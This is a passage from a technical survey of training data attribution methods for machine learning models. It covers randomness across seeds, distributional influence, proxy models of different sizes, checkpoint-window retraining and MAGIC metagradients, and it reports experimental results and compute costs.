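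Resampling the queries gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of queries. But the intervals don't account for the choice of the 50 passages or the 50 seeds. Some noise also remains even after averaging over 50 seeds, so it is unclear how far below 1 the correlations would be without it.

Li and colleagues reduced that noise by pairing the runs. Within each seed, all 51 models started from the same weights and trained on the passages in the same order and in the same batches of eight. Removing a passage left its batch with seven and did not change the later batches. If a seed produced a model with high loss on a query, the models with and without the passage would usually both have high loss on it, and subtracting one loss from the other would cancel the part they shared.

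The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation ρ between the paired outputs. The variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation between runs, so pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the worked example needs about 40 pairs instead of 392. Two runs that start out identical can diverge after a small change, and pairing helps less the more they diverge.

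Each of the experiment's 2,550 runs covered about 1.6 million tokens over three passes through the data. At the prices used for Chinchilla, all the runs together would cost around $7, though probably more in practice. The same number of Chinchilla runs would cost about $3.3 billion. Each document would also be one of more than a billion instead of one of 1,024, so 50 seeds would almost certainly be too few.

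Measuring the effect of removing a group of examples takes fewer seeds. In a second experiment, on the full set of 232,585 passages, Li and colleagues removed the passages that each method ranked highest for a query and retrained with three paired seeds. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Removing the top 128 passages raised perplexity on the query by about 0.9 for both methods, and three seeds and ten queries were too few to tell the methods apart. Removing the top 25% raised it by 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGRA, a difference just larger than the noise. Part of each increase came from training for fewer steps on the smaller dataset, but that part was the same for both methods.

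### Predicting a distribution over models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes the randomness in training part of the definition of influence, rather than only noise to average away. A dataset determines a distribution of possible models, and each training run draws one of them. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distribution of outputs with the example and the distribution without it.

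Three measures of that difference are the change in the average output (which the LDS tests), the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to turn into the other. The choice of measure can affect which data points seem important. In a simple curve-fitting problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more spread out.

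The same thing happened with neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random tenths of a training set and trained 50 models on each remainder. They ranked the removals once by their effect on the average and once by their effect on the variance. The top tenth of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on a concrete-strength dataset and by 11% on handwritten digits, about what chance would give.

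Their approach also explains why earlier researchers found that influence function scores barely correlate with the results of leave-one-out retraining, which led some to conclude that the scores were wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested unrolled differentiation, which follows training step by step to calculate how a small change in an example's weight would alter the final parameters. On the concrete data, they found the same near-zero correlation when they looked at single runs. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose to almost 0.9, even without pairing, which showed that the predictions were good and that noise in the retraining results had hidden this.

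One can predict a distribution without retraining on the reduced data by training several models on the full data and shifting each model's output by its estimated response to the removal. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function as training continues, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof requires that the model settle into a local minimum, but the loss need not be convex. In their tests, however, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

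An average effect can hide a difference that matters in practice. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal. A developer who plans to retrain once would do better to remove the first, but one who plans to train many models and keep the best would do better to remove the second. In a test with ten retrainings, the second example's effect would not appear about 35% of the time.

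Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish models trained with the data from models trained without it. For two bell curves of equal width, this is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, or 0.2 in the worked example above. They argue that training tends towards this case because it consists of many small steps. Two equal bell curves are a poor description of a rare but large effect, like the one in their second example. Measuring influence directly would take hundreds of retrainings with and without the data, so they estimate it from gradients collected during a single run.

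An auditor would want the distribution across training runs when the decision concerns future models, such as whether to drop a data source before the next run. If the worry is a rare failure, the spread matters as well as the average, because data that caused one run in twenty to produce a dangerous model might hardly change the average.

### Fixing every random choice

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix every random choice in training, so a given dataset always produces the same model and the irreducible error is zero. They call this problem single-model data attribution. It is the closest counterpart to an ablation because both concern one particular model.

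If a deployed model has revealed someone's home address, an auditor would want to know whether certain files caused this model to do so, not whether they would have had that effect on average. One retraining with the files removed and everything else unchanged gives the answer. For a model like Chinchilla, that would cost $1.3 million instead of $1 billion. However, the developer must have recorded every random choice and be able to reproduce the run exactly.

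The answer may still be hard to interpret because training can amplify small changes, so removing unrelated files might have altered the output just as much. An auditor could check this by removing a few unrelated sets of the same size, which requires one retraining per set. The result also doesn't carry over to a different seed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging a perfect single-model method over many seeds would give a perfect method for the usual question, which concerns the average over seeds, but a method that predicts this average perfectly may fail on any one model.

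An auditor also cannot always hold everything else fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour affects the data they later learn from, so removing one example can also change the later training data. Replaying the recorded data would then measure a different effect from letting the system collect new data, and an auditor has to decide which counterfactual is relevant before choosing a method.

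### Tuning a method without retraining

Attribution methods are also hard to tune because retraining takes so much compute. The regularisation term λ in an influence function strongly affects the LDS, and the obvious way to choose it is to try several values and keep the one with the highest score. The same retrained models can be used to test every value, so trying more values takes little extra compute, but for a large model, even the first set of retrained models takes too much compute to produce.

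The procedure that Wang and colleagues propose uses only the existing model. As λ increases, the LDS usually rises to a single peak and then falls. They prove that it is still rising as long as an indicator, ξ, is below a certain threshold:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ × t₃), where tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg

Here g is the query gradient, F is a matrix built from the training gradients and used in place of the Hessian, and I is the identity matrix. The indicator lies between 0 and 1. Computing it requires no retraining, but finding the exact threshold does, so they use 0.5 instead and choose the λ that brings the average indicator over a set of test examples closest to 0.5.

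They have no proof that 0.5 is right, but it worked in all six of their settings, which ranged from simple digit classifiers to a model that generates music, and 0.4 or 0.6 did about as well. The chosen λ was often close to the best one. But the procedure chooses only λ. The stage of training from which the gradients are taken also matters a great deal, and nobody has an equivalent rule for choosing it. For one method, taking them after five passes through the data gave the best scores on handwritten digits but did poorly on photographs.

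Poor design choices in attribution methods can go unnoticed for years when testing them takes so many retrainings. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided retraining by fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. Attribution methods often failed to find those documents. One cause was the standard loss function, whose gradient for a word shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident about that word, so the words that carried a well-learned fact hardly counted. Another was averaging over all the words in a document, most of which were irrelevant. With a different loss and only the highest-scoring words, the methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents. On an existing benchmark that does involve retraining, the new loss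 also improved all three methods they tested, one of them almost fivefold.

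## Do small models show how data affects large ones?

Researchers who cannot afford to retrain a large model often retrain small ones instead, called proxy models. They train small models with and without a change to the training data, such as removing 500 travel pages about Sydney, and measure how much the output changes. They then assume that the large model's output would have changed in the same way. The experiment is a real counterfactual test of the small model, but applying its result to the large one is extrapolation.

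A proxy with 175 times less training compute than Chinchilla would have about 5 billion parameters and cost around $7,600 to train, at the prices used earlier. An LDS test with 100 half-size subsets would then cost about $380,000 instead of $66 million. Data teams at frontier companies routinely use proxies to choose their pretraining data, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often make a similar extrapolation with influence methods, testing them on small models and then applying them to large ones.

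Until recently there was little direct evidence that results from small models extrapolate to large ones. As Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DataDecide*, developers usually trained one large model on the data they had chosen using small proxy models and saw that it did well. They did not train large models on the rejected data, so they never saw how those models would have performed.

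### What has to agree

Let s(D) be the small model's loss on some test text after training on dataset D, and t(D) the large model's loss on the same text. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two datasets needs agreement in rank:

if s(A) < s(B), then t(A) < t(B)

Someone who wants to know how much a change in the data mattered needs agreement in size:

t(A) − t(B) ≈ c × (s(A) − s(B)), with the same c for every pair of datasets

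Agreement in size is less likely to hold, and it is also harder to use because c is unknown at first. To find c, one must train the large model at least twice or guess from models of intermediate size.

The assumption can also be about larger or smaller amounts of data. Two models may both perform better when trained on one web collection than on another, yet differ in which of two documents in a collection affected them more. Similarly, a change in data may have the same effect on their average losses over thousands of questions but different effects on their losses on a single question. Data attribution is usually used to measure how particular documents affected one output, whereas most tests of proxies compare whole datasets by their average results.

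### Ten datasets, two sizes of model

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on the same ten datasets. Six were samples from existing collections, such as Wikipedia articles, books and a broad mix of web text. The other four came from algorithms that select text expected to help with a particular task, though one was run in reverse to select the text expected to hurt most.

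The reference model had 760 million parameters, the most that an academic budget allowed, and the smallest proxy had about 40 million. Because smaller models also trained on proportionally less text, a proxy with 57 million parameters, 13 times fewer than the reference model, took 175 times less compute to train.

For each of six test sets, Khaddaj and colleagues plotted the small model's loss against the large model's, with one point per training dataset. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the large model's losses that a straight line through the points accounts for.

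| Test set | R² at 175 times less compute | R² at 370 times less |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 | not given |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

They name SQuAD and TriviaQA as the two tests on which the smallest proxies were less reliable, although the fit on the Pile weakened too. (The exact compute gap in the first column is a little uncertain. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the small model in the same comparison as having 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute in an appendix.)

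An R² of 0.99 supports agreement in size as well as rank, but the ten datasets were very different from one another. It is easy to predict that a model trained only on Markdown files will do worse on stories than one trained on books. Removing a few documents from a pretraining set changes it far less than swapping books for Markdown. If the scatter around the line stays the same, smaller differences in loss lower R². At 0.99, the scatter makes up 1% of the variation. Among candidates whose losses are spread a tenth as widely, the real differences contribute about a hundredth as much variation as before, roughly as much as the scatter, and R² drops to about 0.5.

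A proxy can be useful even on a task it cannot do. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a multiple-choice test about causes and effects, some proxies did no better than random guessing, yet their losses still tracked the large model's closely. This can happen because loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If better data raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 15% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the model still answers incorrectly, but its loss falls.

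Khaddaj and colleagues also compared models on single test questions instead of averages. The small and large models agreed closely on most HellaSwag questions, but on SQuAD the agreement varied widely from question to question. These results are more relevant to explaining a single output than averages are, though the experiments still changed the whole training dataset.

### From whole datasets to training examples

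The image experiments come closer to data attribution. Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK to score the training images with networks of different widths, then tested how well each set of scores predicted the retraining results of the widest network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the LDS was 0.21 when the scores came from the widest network and 0.19 when they came from one about 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

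Using the proxy reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was already low. Even the large network's own attributions scored 0.21, so they predicted its retraining results poorly. Khaddaj and colleagues blame this on the limits of current estimators and the randomness of training, and they acknowledge that the trade-off could change with better estimators.

They also ran a test on CIFAR-10 that does not depend on an estimator. They picked four test photographs and removed groups of training images, including random ones, those TRAK scored highest or lowest, and those most or least similar to the test photograph. On the remaining images, they retrained a narrow version of a network and a wide version with about 64 times as many parameters, eight times each, and averaged the margins. For each photograph, the two versions' margins were almost linearly related (R² between 0.97 and 0.99). This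 is good evidence that, among small classifiers, a narrow network can show how removing groups of images affects a wider one, although four photographs are a very small sample.

For language models, the evidence about individual examples is less direct. Khaddaj and colleagues scored 80 million passages with proxies of 125 million to 760 million parameters, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the best-scoring ones. Every selection beat a random one on the target task, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used four times less compute than the large model. Proxies could rank whole datasets with 175 times less compute, so choosing individual passages seems to need a proxy much closer in size.

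### Proxies of a different design

In those experiments, the small and large networks shared a design and differed mainly in size. An outsider studying a commercial model may not know its design. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the proxy's design differs from the target's. Their main target was ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. They computed TRAK scores on various proxies and measured the scores' LDS against 50 retrainings of the target.

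| Proxy | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, identical to the target | 1 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9, smaller | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.3 | 0.277 |
| Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.099 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 |

The deeper ResNet-9 scored nearly three times as high as the ResNet-18, though the two are almost the same size. Even the tiny ResNet, with 1.5% of the target's parameters, scored twice as high as the ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should match the target's architecture family, and that matching its size matters less.

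Proxy quality also varies within a model family. For a six-layer music-generating transformer, a three-layer version gave almost the same LDS as the target itself (0.448 against 0.458), but a nine-layer version scored only 0.287. For GPT-2, a proxy with 3% of its parameters scored 0.104, against 0.169 for GPT-2 itself, a much larger loss than Khaddaj and colleagues found on ImageNet.

An outsider who can query the target might try to make the proxy more like it by distillation, which means training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and the outputs became more similar, but the LDS hardly changed. TRAK uses gradients, and two networks can produce similar outputs while their gradients point in different directions.

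The GPT-2 in these experiments was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Scores from an ordinary GPT-2 that had never trained on that text predicted the retraining results slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model (an LDS of 0.182 against 0.161). A proxy may therefore do reasonably well partly because it picks up general similarities between texts, which would be weak evidence of how a particular large model used those texts.

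### When the learning rate changes the ranking

Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about ordinary proxies. They compared 23 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text. Ten were mixtures based on the Pile, three were well-known web collections, six varied the share of low-quality pages, and four varied how strictly a filter removed repetitive text. The proxies had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and the targets had 774 million or 1 billion.

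Wang and colleagues' main change was to tune the target separately for each recipe. They tried all 72 combinations of six learning rates (which set the size of each training step), four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, and kept the best result. They argue that a recipe should be judged at its best settings because developers normally tune such settings before a big run. Including the proxies, the project took more than 20,000 training runs.

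With standard learning rates, the proxies' ranking of the recipes had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the ranking on the tuned target. On some individual test domains and benchmarks, the correlation was near zero or negative. A developer who trusted the proxy's top choices could get a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe. But when Wang and colleagues cut the proxies' learning rate to below 0.0001, about a third or less of the usual value, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy.

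Even a small change could reverse a comparison. A 125-million-parameter model did better on a popular web dataset than on a more strictly filtered version of it at one common learning rate, and worse at a slightly higher one. Wang and colleagues explain this with the effect of a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the validation loss changes by approximately

−ηa + ½η²b

The a term is the dot product of the validation and training gradients, so it is large when a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The b term measures how the validation loss curves along the step, and positive curvature cancels part of the gain.

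Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 6. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so B looks better. The ranking flips at 0.05. At a very small learning rate, the squared term is negligible, so the ranking depends on a alone.

That explains why the ranking becomes stable, but not why it should match the ranking of large, well-tuned models. Wang and colleagues argue that a reflects how similar the training data is to the validation data, and that models of different sizes tend to rank datasets by this similarity in the same order. They also prove a version of the claim for random feature models, simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, the ranking is very likely to match that of an infinitely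 wide network. The evidence for real language models is mainly experimental. They recommend learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.000001, which are too low for training a useful model but adequate for comparing datasets. The results also vary less between seeds.

Much of the disagreement with Khaddaj and colleagues comes from the two groups asking different questions. Khaddaj and colleagues trained on very different datasets and did not tune the large model separately for each one. Wang and colleagues included similar data recipes, such as 90% and 100% good-quality pages, and tuned the large model for each one. Both groups could be right if proxies separate very different datasets easily but similar ones unreliably.

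For data attribution, the large model usually exists already. The natural counterfactual removes some documents and keeps the training settings fixed, so the instability that comes from retuning matters less than it does to someone planning the next model. Ordinary proxies can still be unreliable, though. Wang and colleagues also compared small and large models at fixed learning rates, and the rankings matched almost perfectly when both rates were tiny, but developers don't train real models that way. At a normal learning rate, the curvature term is part of the data's effect on the large model, and a proxy with a tiny learning rate leaves most of it out. Wang and colleagues tested their remedy on rankings of whole recipes, so it may not give the right size for an effect or work for a handful of documents.

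### One wrong choice in five

DataDecide, built by Magnusson and colleagues, is the largest public collection of models for testing proxies. It contains 1,050 models, one for every combination of 25 pretraining datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Training them took about 820,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1.6 million, slightly more than retraining Chinchilla once.

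For each pair of datasets, the proxy predicts which will give the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time. Proxies with 150 million parameters, which take roughly 44 times less compute, were right about 80% of the time, so they would get about 60 of the 300 possible pairs wrong.

Some of those mistakes may come from noise in the large models' results rather than from the proxy. For some datasets, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. The difference between two averages of three seeds can then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so when two datasets are close, the large models' averages may rank them in the wrong order.

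Other mistakes happen because one dataset can be better for small models and another for large ones. A ranking at a single size cannot predict the size at which they cross over. Magnusson and colleagues saw frequent crossings, though they found it hard to tell real ones from noise. They also tried fitting curves to models of several sizes and extrapolating them, which could in principle predict a crossing. None of the eight versions led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

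Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, could be predicted with 100,000 times less compute than the target used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat guessing only when they came from partly trained versions of the target models. On two coding benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was useless for prediction, but the probability they gave to correct answers predicted the winner about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, using probability instead of accuracy helped only when the researchers judged the large models by probability too.

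Wang and colleagues object that DataDecide uses the same training settings for every dataset, so its conclusions may be specific to those settings. This objection matters more for choosing data than for working out what effect the data had under those settings.

### Tests against larger models

In 2026 several groups tested small models as proxies for choosing a data mixture, the proportions of web pages, code, books and other sources in a pretraining set. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained pairs of small and large models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked at each size. The rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was about 0.89 or higher for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for proxies with 1 million.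 The comparison stopped at 1 billion parameters, so it does not show that the chosen mixture was the best for the 32-billion-parameter model.

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for models with 1 million parameters. A formula fitted to 512 of them, which adds up the separate contribution of each ingredient, recovered most of the ranking of new mixtures at up to 1 billion parameters. Interactions between ingredients also mattered to the ranking. However, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that mixtures optimised on small models may not suit larger ones, and argues that a formula for the best mixture has to include model size. In support of this, Wang and colleagues mention a proof that the best ratio of factual text to web text can shift substantially as models grow.

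Comparisons with target models above 1 billion parameters are rare and narrow. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) selected fine-tuning data with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used the same selections to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter one. The rankings of the selections under the two models had a correlation of 0.82. However, the larger model has less than five times as many parameters as the smaller one, and the comparison covers only fine-tuning.

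Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used small models to predict the reasoning ability of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Small models often lack this ability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and even tended to fall during training, while that of larger models rose steadily. So they instead measured the probability the small model assigned to a correct solution written by a frontier model, giving more weight to the parts the frontier model was confident about. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this measure tracked the accuracy of 13-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models well.

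However, the comparison with those larger models used a single dataset and varied only how much of it the models had trained on, from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens. It shows that a small model's progress can predict a large model's, but not that both would react the same way to a change in the data's content. Koh and colleagues compared 25 datasets only for a target model of 1.2 billion parameters, where they predicted 81% of the pairs correctly. At 7 billion parameters, they could test just one alternative dataset because further runs were too expensive. They put the cost of training one such model on 500 billion tokens at over $50,000.

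### Behaviours and documents that a proxy misses

If a small model never shows a behaviour, removing data cannot make it show the behaviour less often. For example, if a proxy always fails to write a working exploit, its failures do not show which documents taught a large model to write one. Measuring the probability of a correct answer partly solves this problem, as it did for HellaSwag and for reasoning. But someone has to write the answer in advance, and whatever changes its probability in the small model may not be the reason the large model learned to produce it. Researchers also need the large model to confirm that the substitute measure works, as the two mathematics benchmarks in DataDecide illustrate.

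Studying the effect of a single document is difficult for a different reason. A proxy that keeps the usual ratio of tokens to parameters trains on less text, so its training set may not include the document. If the proxy trains on a random thirteenth of the text, the chance of inclusion is only about 8%. Researchers can add the document deliberately, but it will then make up 13 times as large a share of the training data as it did for the large model. A small model may also have too little capacity to memorise a passage that a large one can repeat word for word.

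The models called large in these studies are also small by current standards. The 760-million-parameter model that Khaddaj and colleagues used took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, which would cost about $160 at the prices used earlier. The largest models in DataDecide cost about $1,600 each, roughly 1/800 of the cost of Chinchilla, which is far below frontier scale. The widest compute gap that Khaddaj and colleagues tested was a factor of 370, and Chinchilla took more than 8,000 times as much compute as their 760-million-parameter model.

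## What does retraining only the last part of training show?

A proxy saves compute by replacing the large model with a small one. Researchers can also save compute by keeping the large model and repeating only part of its training. In fine-tuning-stage retraining, they start from the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without some of its data. In a checkpoint window, they load a checkpoint saved partway through training and repeat a short stretch from there, once with all the data and once with some of it removed.

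### What each test holds fixed

Let P(A) be the model that comes from pretraining on dataset A, and F(M, B) the model that comes from fine-tuning M on dataset B. The finished model is then F(P(A), B). Removing a set of documents R from all of training would give

F(P(A without R), B without R)

Fine-tuning-stage retraining gives

F(P(A), B without R)

If none of the documents in R appear in the pretraining data, the two expressions are the same. Repeating the fine-tuning is therefore the full counterfactual test for a claim about data that the developer used only in fine-tuning. Suppose instead that the 500 travel pages about Sydney were part of pretraining, and someone fine-tunes the model on them again, with and without a few of the pages. The pretrained model has already learned from all 500, so the comparison only measures the effect of training on those few pages a second time.

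A checkpoint window also holds everything before the checkpoint fixed. If the window runs to the end of training, it gives the exact effect of documents that the model saw only after the checkpoint. Most windows stop much earlier to save compute, so they compare two unfinished models, and later training could enlarge or erase the difference.

Outsiders often have a model's final weights but no earlier checkpoints. For this case, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes training the finished model a little further, with and without an example, and comparing the results. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which can differ from what the example contributed during the original training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that data that helped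 form an ability may add little once the model has it, while other data becomes useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites.

A fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens is 150,000 times smaller than a pretraining set of 15 trillion. For a model like Apertus, one pass through the fine-tuning set would cost about $100 at the prices used earlier, compared with $15 million for pretraining. An LDS test with 100 half-size subsets would cost $5,000 instead of $750 million, and the 784 runs needed to detect a small effect despite the randomness of training would cost about $78,000. One such fine-tuning run still takes as much compute as roughly 290,000 ablations on a 1,024-token prompt, but a full retraining takes as much as 44 billion.

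Many researchers save more compute with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of them. This saves up to a third because the backward pass doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights.

### Following a change through training

Partial retraining has made it possible to check a more exact kind of attribution score against real counterfactuals. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes how a model's output would respond to a very small change in the weight of each training example. Researchers call this rate of change a metagradient. MAGIC calculates it exactly by following the change through every step of training, while the usual influence function approximates it from the final model.

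The calculation runs backwards. It starts with how the output depends on the final state of training, which includes the parameters and any running averages that the optimizer keeps. Then, for each step from the last to the first, it does two things:

- It works out how far each example in that step's batch pushed the state, and what that push did to the output. This goes into the example's score.
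- It converts the output's dependence on the state after the step into its dependence on the state before the step, ready for the next round.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. Each training step moves the parameter a tenth of the way towards the value of one example. Step 1 uses example A, which has the value 10, and moves the parameter from 0 to 1. Step 2 uses example B, which has the value 20, and moves it from 1 to 2.9.

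Working backwards, we start with B, which raised the output by 1.9, so its score is 1.9. A raised the parameter by 1, but step 2 keeps only nine tenths of the value it starts from, so A's score is 0.9. The scores correctly predict an output of 2.0 without A and 1.0 without B. With both examples removed, they predict 2.9 − 0.9 − 1.9 = 0.1, but the true output is 0. The prediction is wrong because B moves the parameter further when A is absent, and the scores don't account for this interaction.

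Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image classifier trained from scratch and on two fine-tuned language models. They computed the LDS with every random choice fixed. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using LoRA on about 270,000 instruction examples. MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. It also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

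Some of the gap may come from the choice of target. The earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (a version of the influence function that approximates the Hessian), are designed to predict the average result over seeds, but here they were tested on single runs. Still, a correlation of 0.97 on a model with 2 billion parameters is far higher than any achieved by the proxies or influence functions described so far.

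The scores become less accurate as more data is removed, and the decline was visible when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped 20%. This is the error from the two-example case on a larger scale. Ilyas and Engstrom also removed data at random, which mixes helpful and harmful examples whose effects partly cancel. Removing the 1% of examples with the highest scores changes the model more, so accurate predictions for random subsets don't guarantee equally accurate predictions for that removal.

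A metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as the training run itself, partly because the algorithm cannot store every intermediate state and has to recompute many of them. It covers only one query, but it predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data on that query, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes in proposing a way to cover many queries together. A direct retraining tests only one removal, but on any number of queries. MAGIC therefore suits someone with one output to explain and many possible causes. It would cost $300 to $500 per query for the fine-tuning set above, and $45 million to $75 million for all of Apertus's pretraining, assuming that the calculation worked at all.

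MAGIC may not work over a whole training run, because it requires training to be smooth: a slight change in an example's weight must change the slope only slightly. If doubling a small change in weight doesn't roughly double its effect, no linear score can predict much. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures fail this requirement and that finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and begin the calculation from there. The scores then cover only the data after that point, so the result is attribution over a very long checkpoint window rather than the whole run.

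### A full run and a hundred steps

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested how long the window can be. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions of a calculation, and short pieces of code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. Lee and colleagues used 200 add-then-multiply problems for testing, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3.

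MAGIC failed on a full run of the smaller model. The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through the calculation. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45% compounds to a factor of around 10⁵⁹, but the largest value that the 32-bit numbers commonly used for this work can hold is about 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. A number format with a larger range would not have made the scores useful, because removing a block of text cannot change the loss by anything like 10⁵⁹. A slope that steep can only be accurate for extremely small changes in an example's weight.

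Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the metagradient at each step. This removed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With only 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither figure differs significantly from zero, but neither rules out a moderate correlation. The capped scores are also no longer the exact slopes that MAGIC is supposed to compute. The result shows that these full-run scores are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that no full-run score could work.

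MAGIC's predictions were much more accurate over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model and trained each for 100 more steps on text it had not yet seen. They repeated each 100-step window 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the text each time. They then compared the changes in loss on eight test problems with MAGIC's predictions.

| Problems solved at the start of the window (of 200) | Median LDS | Range over the eight test problems |
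|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 0.980 to 0.995 |
| 17 | 0.863 | 0.777 to 0.960 |
| 89 | 0.992 | 0.983 to 0.996 |
| 174 | 0.991 | 0.985 to 0.994 |

Each window covered about 26 million tokens, 1/114 of the full run, so all 48 repetitions together took less than half the compute of training the model once. A simpler score, the dot product of the training and test gradients at the start of the window, reached only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows of larger models where it was tested. It barely predicted the retraining results, even though its ranking of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful looked plausible.

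Attribution was reliable only over short windows. In the smaller model, with batches of 256 text blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Larger batches also gave better results, but they were used with fewer steps, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The windows captured only small changes in loss. The number of problems solved changed by a few at most within a window, and the large improvements happened over longer stretches of training.

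Even an accurate score for a block of text applied only to the run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, the optimizer or its settings and scored the same blocks again, the correlation between the new and original rankings was between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave similarly low correlations. A developer could use such scores to explain what happened in one window of training, but they would be almost useless for choosing individual documents for the next run.

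Patterns for whole families did carry over. In the window where the model first solved some of the test problems, worked examples and isolated facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as expected from their share of the data. They appeared almost as often among the most harmful 5%, so the scores showed that the model was sensitive to these families, but not that either was useful overall.

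Lee and colleagues removed each family from a longer stretch of training, with three seeds per family. When they removed the same amount of random data instead, the model solved 148 of the 200 problems on average. It solved 126 without isolated facts, 139 without code, 144 without verbal descriptions, and none without worked examples. This ranking of the four families matched their ranking by sensitivity, but four items would match by chance one time in 24, so the result is suggestive at best. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, and a model that never sees the format may fail for that reason alone.

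### Why long windows fail

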